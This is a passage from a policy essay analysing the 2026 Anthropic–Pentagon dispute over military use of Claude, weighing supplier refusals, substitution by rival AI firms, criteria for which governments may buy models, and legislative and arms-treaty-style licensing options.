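But Thayer's account does not fit the order of events. Anthropic's limits were there from the start, and it was the Pentagon that asked to change them.

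The dependence was also temporary. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported Michael's estimate on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the military's classified work had moved to other models. The work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier. Half a year is a long time during a war, and a supplier in Anthropic's position owes its customer fair notice and help with the transition, but it is harder to see why it would also owe new terms.

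Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, treat this kind of dependence as a fault in the design of military systems. They define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep control of six things:

- the policy on which AI outputs may inform which actions
- the routing of tasks between models
- the choice of model version and the timing of upgrades
- the rules on refusals and on passing hard cases upward
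- the logs that let investigators reconstruct a decision
- the final approval of any action

A supplier can weaken this control without meaning any harm, by building restrictions into its model, changing the model in an update, threatening to withdraw it, or keeping its workings hidden. Wei and Shu add the subtler danger that officers get used to what a model will and won't do and start to plan around it. The supplier's policy then becomes military habit, although no one in the government has chosen it.

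Not all of these dangers apply to Claude. A deployed version of Claude does not change, so surprise updates are a greater risk with a live cloud service like OpenAI's. Built-in refusals and the threat of withdrawal are more serious concerns with Anthropic.

Wei and Shu want the state to own the software that sits between the models and the commanders, so that it can swap one supplier's model for another's. They would test any military system by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Their argument is conceptual, and they keep the details of their design secret, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works or what it costs. But if the Pentagon's systems passed this test, it would not need to force terms on Anthropic, because it could switch to another model unless every available one refused the same task.

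The more easily the Pentagon can replace Anthropic, the weaker the complaint that Anthropic's refusal amounts to a private veto, but the less harm the refusal prevents.

### What a refusal prevents when a rival accepts

A rough formula shows how much depends on the other suppliers:

harm avoided = chance of misuse × cost of misuse × share of misuse that rivals would not enable

Suppose, using invented numbers, that giving a government unrestricted access to a model creates a 10 per cent chance, over one year, of a surveillance programme that is legal but wrong, and that the programme would lead officials to investigate 1,000 innocent people. The expected harm is 0.10 × 1,000, or 100 wrongful investigations. A refusal prevents only the investigations that would not have happened anyway with a rival's model.

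| Invented situation | Share rivals would not enable | Wrongful investigations avoided |
|---|---|---|
| No rival has a comparable model | 100% | 100 |
| Rivals would enable most of the misuse | 40% | 40 |
| A rival accepts every lawful use, but its safeguards block a little | 2% | 2 |
| A rival accepts every lawful use and blocks nothing | 0% | 0 |

The danger is the same in every row. Anthropic could be completely right about the risk and still prevent nothing by refusing.

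The Pentagon's position in late 2026 is close to the bottom of the table. Rozenshtein predicted in February that if Anthropic held firm, the government would "simply get unconstrained AI from someone else". OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted the Pentagon's terms. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 31 August that the department's GenAI.mil platform offered models from all three. Michael, who has an obvious interest in saying so, says Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and find Grok faster than either.

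The share may not be exactly zero, because a company can accept every lawful use and still supply a model that sometimes refuses. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. OpenAI says it rejected this clause and that the final agreement omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but retracted the confirmation a few hours later. If OpenAI's account is right, its safeguards may still stop some of the uses that Anthropic worried about.

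Refusing has some value even if it only delays the misuse. If the Pentagon needs six months to replace a supplier, and the 100 wrongful investigations would be spread evenly over the year, refusing prevents 50 of them in the first year and none after that. Congress could also use those months to change the law, though it may not.

Other adjustments make refusal look worse. The formula assumes that the customer obeys any limit it has accepted, but Anthropic cannot check this. If the limit worked only half the time, every figure in the last column would halve. Refusing can also increase harm if a less careful company takes over the work. If the replacement model had a 12 per cent chance of the same abuse, the expected harm would rise from 100 wrongful investigations to 120.

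Christensen gives three reasons why an arms seller should not assume that its own sale makes no difference. An extra seller pushes down prices, so the customer can afford more weapons. The seller's weapons may be better than its rivals'. And a country that sells arms to a regime loses any chance of persuading others to stop. Price probably matters little to a customer as rich as the Pentagon, but quality could matter for tasks that Claude does best. Anthropic's refusal did not stop its rivals from signing. OpenAI did strengthen its wording on domestic surveillance in March, after the dispute had drawn attention to the subject, but nobody has shown that the refusal caused this.

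A company that sells has trouble supporting the claim that someone else would have sold anyway. In a later paper, *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this claim the inconsequence argument. When Hong Kong's police fired British-made tear gas at protesters, Philip Hammond, then British foreign secretary, used the argument by remarking that they could have bought it from the United States. To make the argument honestly, a seller would have to know what its rivals are offering, in what quantity, when and at what price. Britain sometimes issued open licences that set no limit on quantity and required no record of value, so it could not have made that comparison. An AI company that allows any lawful use and cannot see what the customer does is in much the same position, because it cannot show that a rival's model would have done the same work.

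### Reasons that survive substitution

Even if refusing prevents nothing, a company may have good reason to refuse. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, considers an arms dealer who says that if he doesn't make the sale, somebody else will. Gardner answers that the dealer has to justify his own deals, regardless of how many deals are made in total. The dealer may cite his rivals' deals in his defence only if he sold to prevent them. Most dealers sell to make money, so they cannot use this defence.

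Gardner's condition is also a fair test for AI companies. A developer could defend a Pentagon contract if it took the work to keep out a less careful supplier and insisted on safeguards that supplier would have left off, but not just because it later noticed that a competitor would have signed. The test also applies to Anthropic's earlier decision to supply the Pentagon, since the company could have left that work to others.

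Christensen discusses an example from the philosopher Victor Tadros. A soldier is about to kill a villager and offers a passer-by some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager will die either way, yet it is surely wrong to accept. This suggests that what people do themselves matters even when it doesn't change the outcome. Christensen adds that the passer-by intends the death, while an arms seller usually only foresees that someone may get hurt. An AI company is normally in the seller's position, so the case against it is weaker than the example suggests.

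Christensen also argues that a sale can do harm by expressing indifference. When another country sells weapons to a brutal government, the people living under that government may reasonably conclude that the seller does not care about them either. Each new seller adds to this harm, even if the quantity of weapons stays the same. The argument is somewhat persuasive for public contracts but less so for secret surveillance, because people cannot feel insulted by a company if they never learn it was involved.

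A developer's knowledge of its own model is a stronger reason to refuse when the government can buy a replacement, because the warning is useful whichever model it buys. If a company risks its Pentagon contract because it does not trust its model to choose targets alone, commanders have better evidence of its doubts than they would get from a manual. They might then test the replacement more strictly, though there is no public sign that the Pentagon has done so.

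Anthropic would prevent much more harm if its competitors refused the same uses. In the invented example, the share would go back to 100 per cent because the Pentagon would have no other supplier. Thayer's complaint about a private veto would then be accurate, since a handful of companies could stop an elected government from doing something the law allows.

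## Does preferring democracies and allies impose a contested political judgment?

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over what an accepted customer could do with Claude. Anthropic would not accept a Chinese ministry as a customer at all, whatever it wanted the model for, and a rule like this needs its own defence.

Some people think a supplier should favour democracies, others think it should judge each state by how it treats people in peace and war, and others think it should treat all lawful governments alike. Critics in countries that companies turn away or keep waiting object that a foreign firm has no right to rank states at all.

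### The case for democracies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, that there are limits to how inhumane most people will be, and that AI could remove this check. He worries most about fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI advice on strategy, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck". A government that had all of these might be almost impossible to overthrow, and if its models were far enough ahead, other countries could not defend themselves against it. Because each generation of AI helps to build the next, he fears that whichever country leads may continue to extend its lead.

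Amodei thinks only comparably powerful AI can counter these tools, so he wants democracies to have it. He gives this as his reason for supplying defence and intelligence agencies in the United States and its democratic allies. He prioritises defending Ukraine and Taiwan, and he also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within.

Amodei's trust in elected governments is conditional. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of non-democratic countries that merely host large data centres. He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. Democratic safeguards normally stop armies and spies from turning on the population, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around the safeguards. Amodei says these are already eroding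 in some democracies. He would therefore let democracies use AI for defence except in ways that make them "more like our autocratic adversaries".

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner adds that democracies in a tight race with authoritarian states would have no time to be careful about safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the same argument and calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months. As an example, it says that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Claude Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used it to find flaws in American infrastructure before anyone had repaired them.

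In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, but he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. These are good questions about drone armies, but they are less damaging to the Mythos example because an attacker can use a newly found software flaw immediately and needs no factories.

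Preferring democracies, preferring allies and preferring one's own country are three different positions. Even if Amodei is right about China, a company can't use his argument to decide how to treat India, which is a democracy but has no alliance with the United States. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, said that AI companies "have a responsibility to put America's national security first". A Norwegian could agree with everything Amodei writes about dictatorship and still reject the claim that American security should come first.

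### What could make a state a rightful user of force

Whether a government must be democratic to be legitimate is "intensely debated", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*. Two of the best-known philosophers on the subject give different answers.

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) sorts societies into five kinds. Liberal peoples are constitutional democracies. Decent peoples are not liberal, but they are peaceful, respect human rights and consult all groups in society before making decisions. Benevolent absolutisms respect human rights but give their people no meaningful political role. Outlaw states are aggressive or violate human rights, and burdened societies are held back by their history or poverty. Rawls's example of a decent people is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country whose rulers tolerate other faiths and do not attack their neighbours.

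Rawls holds that any society that is not aggressive and honours human rights may defend itself by force, even if its people cannot vote. He also holds that a liberal society becomes an outlaw state if it goes to war for wealth or power.

Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, argues that a government is legitimate, meaning morally justified in imposing laws on a territory, only if it does a credible job of protecting the most basic human rights of everyone it rules, respects those rights in doing so, and did not wrongly depose a legitimate predecessor. Unlike Rawls, Buchanan also requires democratic authorisation where a country has the institutions to make it possible. The rulers of Kazanistan would pass this test only if democracy were not yet feasible there. *The human right to political participation* similarly argues that human rights cannot secure legitimacy unless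 they include a right to take part in politics.

Rawls and Buchanan disagree because they start from different problems. Rawls wants terms on which peoples with different traditions could live in peace, and he considers it an important good for a people to decide its own future. Buchanan starts from the equal worth of individuals and asks what could justify some of them ruling the rest. Rawls is therefore more worried about outsiders pressing a society to become liberal, while Buchanan is more worried about rulers who do not answer to the people they rule. A company cannot settle this disagreement by testing its models.

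The philosopher Catherine Audard thinks Rawls's standards for tolerating non-liberal societies are too relaxed because they allow too many limits on human rights. She also describes the opposite complaint, from John Gray and Barry Hindess, that Rawls applies a liberal pattern to the whole world.

Neither Rawls nor Buchanan was writing about suppliers, and a state's right to defend itself does not give it a right to buy Claude. But Rawls does allow well-ordered peoples to refuse economic and other assistance to outlaw states, and he says that the decision is "essentially a matter of political judgment" about the likely consequences. If refusing to help outlaw states is a matter of political judgment, refusing to help a monarchy that has attacked nobody is at least as much so.

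### Judging states by what they do

A company could avoid part of this disagreement by judging a government only on how it treats people, not on how it came to power. Buchanan's first two conditions point in this direction, as does Christensen's argument that arms sellers should refuse regimes that kill their own citizens or attack other countries. The same standard would then apply to friends and rivals. Elected governments and monarchies alike can bomb hospitals or keep their soldiers within the law. For a supplier trying to predict misuse, what a state did with its last weapons is also better evidence than its constitution.

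The laws of war bind an invader and a defender equally, so a Russian unit that carefully spared Ukrainian civilians would be obeying those laws while taking part in a war of aggression. A company that judged states by their record in war would need to ask whether a state had started the war as well as how it was fighting, and governments often dispute both.

The evidence may also arrive too late. Nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon had not published its findings. A company could rely on courts and United Nations investigators instead of making its own findings, but both are slow, and powerful states can keep them out.

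### Equal treatment, and who may rank states

The idea that all lawful governments should have the same access rests on the sovereign equality of states, a founding principle of the United Nations. The Chinese government applied this principle to AI in its October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, asserting that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their social system.

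The case for treating governments equally is better than its most prominent supporter might suggest. If every supplier sold only to its own political camp, countries outside the richest camps would get the worst tools. Rawls supports part of the reasoning, since he thinks liberal governments should not pay other peoples to become more liberal. A company that treated governments equally could still refuse certain uses to all of them, as Microsoft says it does with mass surveillance of civilians.

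Other critics object less to any particular ranking than to who is doing the ranking. In *The Dilemma of Realistic Utopia*, written for a research project funded by China's Guangdong province, Tan (2024) argues that Rawls's categories put decent hierarchical peoples, outlaw states and burdened societies in "an inferior position". Rawls drew this criticism even though he was trying to be fair to non-liberal societies and had no commercial interest in them. A company that has American shareholders and has testified to the Senate about putting America first can hardly expect people in Guangzhou to accept its list as impartial.

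Politicians in allied countries have made a similar complaint. Christakis records that after the US government's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, the French left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, had already told Schaefer that Europe could not depend on private companies or on decisions made elsewhere to understand its own vulnerabilities.

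One reply is that nobody needs special standing to turn down a customer. A shopkeeper can refuse to serve someone without claiming authority over them. This reply works well when the customer can go elsewhere, but Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, pointed out to Schaefer that selective distribution creates a "bottleneck for access to this power". In April 2026, when no rival had released anything like Mythos, a refusal could leave a country's banks exposed. Timmers's objection has lost some force since, because OpenAI has supplied European agencies with strong cyber models of its own.

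Even if Anthropic has no standing to judge a state, the objection also does not establish that the state has a right to buy from it. The Chinese government has proposed licensing its own AI exports, so it evidently accepts that someone may choose among foreign customers. Its stronger objection is that a private company should not make that choice.

### Where the criteria come apart

The table compares five states. The column on human rights gives one prominent fact or allegation for each state and is not a score.

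| State | Government | Tie to the United States | Human rights and conduct in war | Publicly known access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Elected | Home government of the main companies | Strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children | Military use of several companies' models; Anthropic's terms of January 2026 allowed offensive hacking |
| Germany | Elected | NATO ally | No recent war of its own or large-scale repression | Llama for national security; no tests of Mythos by mid-April 2026 |
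| Israel | Elected | Close partner | International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for its prime minister in November 2024 over alleged crimes in Gaza, which Israel denies | Microsoft cloud and AI services, some of them withdrawn from one military unit |
| United Arab Emirates | Hereditary monarchies, no parties | Close partner | Has jailed peaceful critics, including the activist Ahmed Mansoor | OpenAI agreement on a computing cluster and nationwide ChatGPT |
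| China | One-party state | Rival | Mass surveillance and repression of Uyghurs | No sales from Anthropic or OpenAI; can download open models |

A developer that favours democracies, allies or governments with good human rights records would exclude China under any of these criteria. China would qualify for access only if the developer treated all governments equally.

These positions lead to different conclusions about the United Arab Emirates. The country fails a test based on democracy but passes one based on friendly relations with the United States. Rawls might call it a benevolent absolutism if it honoured human rights, but it jails peaceful critics, which counts against that. Buchanan would probably be stricter, because a rich and well-administered country has the means to hold real elections. A test based on conduct could rule out surveillance tools but allow a system for hospitals.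 OpenAI made none of these distinctions when it explained its agreement.

Judging Israel by whether it is a democracy gives a different answer from judging it by its conduct. It is also hard to say how democratic Israel is for this purpose. Israeli citizens elect their government, but Palestinians under Israeli military rule in the West Bank cannot vote in those elections. Buchanan's conditions cover everyone under a state's power, so a company that looked only at citizens' voting rights would overlook the people most likely to suffer from misuse. Microsoft withdrew services only from the unit whose conduct was in question, which handled this better than a ranking of states could have.

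Germany passes every test and still waited, so principles about states do not explain who got Mythos first.

### Hacking for one state

By January 2026 the Pentagon could use Claude for offensive hacking, which Anthropic forbids its ordinary customers. In its paper *2028*, Anthropic lists hacking of foreign companies and governments among the reasons to fear the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic therefore lets the United States use Claude for the same kind of act that it holds against China.

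The best defence is that the purpose of an operation matters. Suppose a Chinese agency breaks into a dissident's phone to arrest her, and an American agency breaks into the Chinese agency's network to warn her. Few people would judge the two acts alike. This is a sound argument for allowing hacking for some purposes, but the Pentagon's terms, as publicly described, allow offensive cyber operations without limiting them to defending anyone, or even to autocratic targets.

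Democracies sometimes target other democracies. Rawls writes that the United States overturned the democracies of Allende in Chile, Arbenz in Guatemala and Mossadegh in Iran through covert operations, without its own public's knowledge. Officials could justify this to themselves by casting weak democracies as threats to national security. This history weakens the argument from accountability for covert operations, where accountability matters most. Voters and journalists can restrain a government when they know what it is doing, but they seldom know about offensive hacking, and Anthropic cannot see it either.

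Rawls also offers evidence for Amodei's side. He notes that firmly established liberal democracies have not fought one another since 1800, so arming them may be safer for other democracies than arming anyone else. But his explanation for this peace holds only to the extent that democracies approach an ideal that includes basic health care for all citizens and public financing of elections. The United States does not guarantee health care to all its citizens, and private money pays for most of its election campaigns. Rawls expected actual democracies, with their "great shortcomings", to keep intervening in weaker countries.

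The permission is also narrower than the argument for it. If democracies may hack because autocracies threaten them, a Ukrainian cyber unit has at least as good a claim as an American one. On the public record, however, Anthropic has given this permission only to the United States. It may have secret agreements with allies, or the US government may object to such agreements.

### Surveillance of everyone else

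In his February statement refusing the Pentagon's terms, Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The limit therefore did not protect people in other countries, such as Indonesia or Germany.

Kristina Irion, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, wrote in Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans* that this framing of the dispute should unsettle the rest of the world. She argued that if the law and the companies restrict only domestic surveillance, everyone else becomes a legitimate target. She also doubted that contracts would protect even Americans, and thought that only limits built into the model would be a reliable deterrent.

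It is reasonable to treat domestic surveillance as especially dangerous, because a government that watches its own citizens can identify protest organisers, a journalist's sources or wavering members of an opposition party, and then send the police or the tax authorities after them. Amodei imagines an AI that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never openly said so. Citizens watched this closely might lose the ability to vote the government out, which is their best way of correcting its other abuses. Most people abroad are far more subject to their own government's power than to that of the US government, which cannot, for example, arrest a Brazilian in São Paulo.

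This justifies a stricter rule at home, but not the absence of any rule abroad. A foreign power that can read Brazilian legislators' private messages could blackmail them and so threaten Brazil's self-government. The United States also uses some of its most severe powers, such as air strikes, almost entirely on foreigners. Buchanan (2011) argues in *Reciprocal legitimation* that a state's legitimacy even toward its own citizens depends on whether it respects the human rights of people in other states. If so, an American should care about the family in Jakarta partly because her government's right to rule her depends on how it treats them.

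Amodei's essay makes the asymmetry harder to defend. He suggests that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity, and such a crime does not depend on the victims' nationality. He presumably means totalitarian repression, not the ordinary work of American intelligence agencies, but a contract that mentions only Americans does not distinguish between them. A better limit would forbid bulk analysis of civilians' private lives anywhere and allow targeted work on foreign armies, weapons programmes and spies.

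The Pentagon would have liked a rule protecting everyone on earth even less. Anthropic lost the contract over a narrower limit protecting Americans, and it could fairly say that the broader rule had no chance. That explains why it might have settled for the narrower limit in a negotiation, but Amodei defended that limit on principle, not as a compromise.

Amodei draws a similar line for weapons. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States but accepted that countries might need them against foreign adversaries, as when Russia invaded Ukraine. The line is easier to defend for weapons used against an invading army than for bulk data collection by intelligence agencies, which mostly affects people who aren't attacking anyone.

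### Selling to everyone is also a choice

A company that sold to all lawful governments on the same terms would still have to make a political judgment about which governments are lawful. Taiwan elects its government, but most states do not recognise it as a country. The Taliban control Afghanistan, but very few states recognise them as its government. If the company used a list from the United Nations or its own foreign ministry, it would be adopting somebody else's political decision.

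Selling on equal terms would also have unequal effects. If every interior ministry could buy the same surveillance model, each would gain power over people who had nothing comparable, including dissidents. Governments with money and data centres would gain more than those without.

Buchanan gives her a reason to blame the supplier. He imagines someone who could prevent a murder, without risk or sacrifice, by signalling to a nearby policeman, but who does nothing. This person has not violated the victim's rights, but Buchanan argues he has wronged the victim by treating the victim's most basic interests as if they did not matter. A company that knowingly sells surveillance tools to a repressive ministry has done more than stand by. Buchanan limits the duty to help to cases where the burden is not too great. A company could argue that losing a customer exceeds that limit, but it could not excuse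 itself by claiming to be neutral.

Refusing all governments would not be neutral either. If every American developer did so, states with their own AI industries would gain an advantage over the rest, and China would gain the most. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". That overstates the effect of one company's withdrawal, since several American developers now compete for government contracts.

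Some policies are more partisan than others. A ban on mass surveillance of civilians that binds every customer places the same restriction on American and Chinese officials, whereas a policy of keeping the United States ahead would require Chinese officials to accept permanent disadvantage. Both policies are political in some sense, but the ban is much easier to justify to people on both sides.

### Which part survives the three-part test

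The test covers whether people with opposing politics recognise the harm, whether a rule is based on conduct or identity, and whether the company applies the rule evenly. Applying the test to the preference for democracies and allies requires examining each reason for that preference separately.

Companies can guard against some dangers without favouring any state. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but makes an exception for biological weapons, because "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". A company can refuse to help anyone make these weapons, including democracies, and pass all three parts of the test.

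Refusing a state because it has used similar tools to persecute civilians also relies less on contested political judgment. Officials who would dispute the facts about Xinjiang or Gaza seldom defend persecution itself, and the rule is based on what the state did. But it is even-handed only if the company would also apply it to an American ally and to the United States.

Democratic accountability is still useful as evidence of how a government will behave. Independent courts, a free press and a legislature that can demand documents all make it more likely that someone will discover misuse and stop it. A company can check whether a country has these institutions, and a country without them can create them. This evidence supports giving an accountable government more trust in areas that its courts and legislature can inspect, but much less in a secret programme. It gives no reason to prefer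 a democracy that is an American ally to one that is not.

A company can reasonably fear that a government will seize or redirect the technology, too. But if it applied that concern evenly, it would have to count it against the United States, whose defence secretary threatened to compel Anthropic.

The aim of keeping the United States and its allies ahead fails the test. A Chinese or Iranian official would not see an American lead as protection from harm. The rule also favours states by identity, and it cannot apply equally to all of them because only one side can be ahead. Amodei's view that the world would be much safer if democracies led is a judgment about which states ought to have power, and a company that acts on it is taking a side. He may be right, and many people who live in democracies, and many who wish they did, would agree with him.

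Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies comes closer to a rule about conduct. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes starting with like-minded democracies, letting members keep authority over their own affairs, and gradually admitting other countries prepared to meet the coalition's standards. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he recommends for the United States. Those include banning law enforcement from using autonomous weapons and stopping the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance. US law still allowed those purchases when he published the essay, so the United States did not yet qualify if the entry rules are applied evenly.

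## Who else could decide, and would their decision be more legitimate?

Under Amodei's proposal, a coalition of elected governments would set the entry rules, but no such coalition exists. For now, the rules come mostly from contract talks. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observed that negotiators, not legislatures or international forums, were deciding whether AI may kill without human oversight. By contrast, states govern nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research through binding, though imperfect, treaties.

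Any institution that took over the decision would need authority that people recognise and enough technical knowledge to use that authority well. It should also give a voice to people abroad, and its rules should hold even when the government of the day wants to abuse the technology. No candidate does well on all four points.

| Who decides | Authority | Technical knowledge | Voice for people abroad | Protection against the government of the day |
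|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Only its right to decline a sale | Best on the model, poor on the battlefield | As customers, if at all | Lasts until the government finds another supplier |
| Congress | Strong for Americans | Borrowed from staff and witnesses | None | Good, if someone enforces the law |
| Export licensing | Officials acting under a law | Mixed | Indirect, through tests of the buyer's conduct | Weak, since the government grants the licences |
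| International agreement | Consent of states | Government experts | Best, but only through governments | Weak where powerful states block it or stay out |
| Public panels | None in law so far | Low at first | Possible but untested | None without a law behind them |

### A law from Congress

When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to other suppliers. Rozenshtein argues for legislation mainly because a law would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, and would outlast both the president and Anthropic's chief executive. He adds that reasonable people disagree about how much automated surveillance is right and whether autonomous weapons might reduce casualties, and that Americans have a legislature to settle such disagreements.

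Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, and what companies must or must not build into the systems they sell to the government. It already does similar things through procurement law and the annual defence bill. When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, Congress had required some reports on military AI but had set no substantive rules on what the military may do with it.

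Rozenshtein imagines a president in 2029 who wants help with asylum applications and finds xAI unwilling. That president could inherit xAI's Grok on classified Pentagon networks and at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory. This scenario is a good test of the proposal. A law on the buyer would apply in the same way whatever the company's politics. If Congress had banned the use, no supplier could provide it, and if Congress had allowed it, the president could replace xAI with another supplier.

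A law that regulates the seller is riskier, because a Congress loyal to the president could forbid companies from designing their systems to refuse any lawful government request. Neither xAI nor Anthropic would then be free to say no, which would violate Rozenshtein's own principle that neither side may conscript the other.

Congress has begun to act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the draft largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. It would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. The phrase comes from existing Pentagon policy, which never clearly defined it, so the draft spells out what it means for a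 weapon's design:

- Operators must be able to supervise the system, stop it and take manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- Pentagon testers must check it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The Pentagon must keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft also bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on AI choosing nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill.

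Putting these rules into law would make them harder to undo. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the current directive on autonomous weapons is internal policy, not a statute. A defence secretary can therefore change it without a vote in Congress. A statute would also give more force to contract clauses like OpenAI's, which rely on existing law.

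But Congress would not be adopting Anthropic's position. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, which is disappointing because the limits on surveillance are mainly a political question.

The draft may also change or fail. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put robust limits in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

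Even a good law would need people to carry it out. The draft gives the testing work to a Pentagon office whose budget the department proposed to cut by two-thirds. Congress also answers to Americans, so its members have little electoral reason to protect foreigners from mass surveillance. The companies' contracts do not protect foreigners from it either.

### How governments license arms sales

A law about the Pentagon would not determine which foreign governments may buy a model. States control weapons exports through licences. A manufacturer that wants to sell missiles abroad applies to its own government, which examines the buyer and the likely use before deciding.

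*The Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2013) sets common rules for these decisions. The UN General Assembly adopted it in April 2013, and it took effect in December 2014. It covers eight categories of weapon, from battle tanks and warships to small arms, along with their ammunition and parts. Each member must run a national control system and take every application through two stages.

Article 6 forbids a government to authorise a sale that would break a UN Security Council embargo or one of the government's other treaty obligations. It also forbids a sale if the government knows, when it decides, that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes.

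If an application passes Article 6, the government must consider its risks under Article 7. It must assess whether the weapons would undermine peace and security, and whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of the laws of war or of human rights law, or an act of terrorism or organised crime. It then considers ways to reduce the danger, such as a programme agreed with the buyer. It must refuse the application if an "overriding risk" remains.

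Suppose an air force that has bombed hospitals applies to buy guided bombs. If the exporting government knows the bombs will be used on more hospitals, Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty forbids the sale. If it only fears this, it has to weigh the risk under Article 7, perhaps after offering to train the air force's targeting staff. It must refuse if the remaining risk is "overriding", but the treaty does not define that word, so two honest governments could look at the same record and reach different answers.

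A government could also avoid Article 6 by not seeking out information that would trigger it. Control Arms (2026), a coalition that campaigns on the arms trade, argues in its guidance that Article 6 implicitly requires a risk assessment too. It says officials must gather all relevant information reasonably available to the state as a whole, including reports by UN investigators. On this reading, a licensing office could not claim ignorance of information held by the foreign ministry.

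These tests have an advantage over the criteria that AI companies use. They concern what the buyer is likely to do, not whether it is a democracy or an ally, and Article 7 requires the exporter to apply them in an "objective and non-discriminatory manner". Governments with very different politics, including those of China, Britain, France and Germany, have joined the treaty and so accepted, at least on paper, a standard based on conduct. They would not all have accepted a standard that put American allies first.

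Several of the most important arms exporters are not members of the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT). The ATT Secretariat's *Treaty Status* lists 118 members. Russia, India and Saudi Arabia never joined, and Israel and the United Arab Emirates have signed but not ratified. The United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not become a member, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Solmirano's *Status of Participation* (2026) reports that 33 of the world's 50 largest arms exporters are members, but they account for less than half of the global trade.

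Members also enforce the treaty themselves. The ministers who decide whether the risk is overriding often want good relations with the buyer, so licensing offers little protection against a government determined to sell.

A licence permits a sale but does not require it, so a missile maker may turn down a customer its government has approved. Licensing AI models in this way would therefore leave companies free to refuse customers, but add a public minimum standard for sales. American export controls on models already do roughly this, but without a published standard.

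The comparison applies only to exports, and an American company that supplies the Pentagon isn't exporting anything. Even a perfect treaty on AI exports would not have applied to the dispute over Claude.

### Where a model differs from a missile

A model on the company's own servers raises different problems for a licensing office than one installed on the customer's.

| | Missile | Model on the company's servers | Model on the customer's servers |
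|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier take it back? | No, though it can stop sending spare parts | Yes, almost at once | No |
| Can the customer copy it? | Only by building a factory | Not directly, though it can train another model on the answers | Yes, if it can extract the files |
| Can it change after the sale? | Slowly, through refits | Whenever the company updates it | Only if the customer accepts a new version |
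| What is it for? | Attack | Almost any office or technical task | Almost any office or technical task |

The Arms Trade Treaty only encourages a government to reconsider an export licence if it learns something new after granting it. That is understandable, because the weapons may already have been delivered. If an AI model runs on the developer's servers, the government could review the licence every year and suspend it if the customer started to abuse people. But the government could also threaten to cut off a hospital or bank that had done nothing wrong, so the rules would have to limit the grounds for suspension and require notice.

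Installing a model on a customer's systems calls for more caution at the start than selling tanks does, because a customer who gets hold of the model's files can make a thousand copies and pass them on.

Model updates also make licensing difficult. A government might license a model in spring because it can find flaws in software but cannot exploit them, and by autumn a new version might do both. A licence for a named product would then cover an ability that nobody had assessed. A licence would work better if it set limits on the model's capabilities and required a new application for any version that exceeded them.

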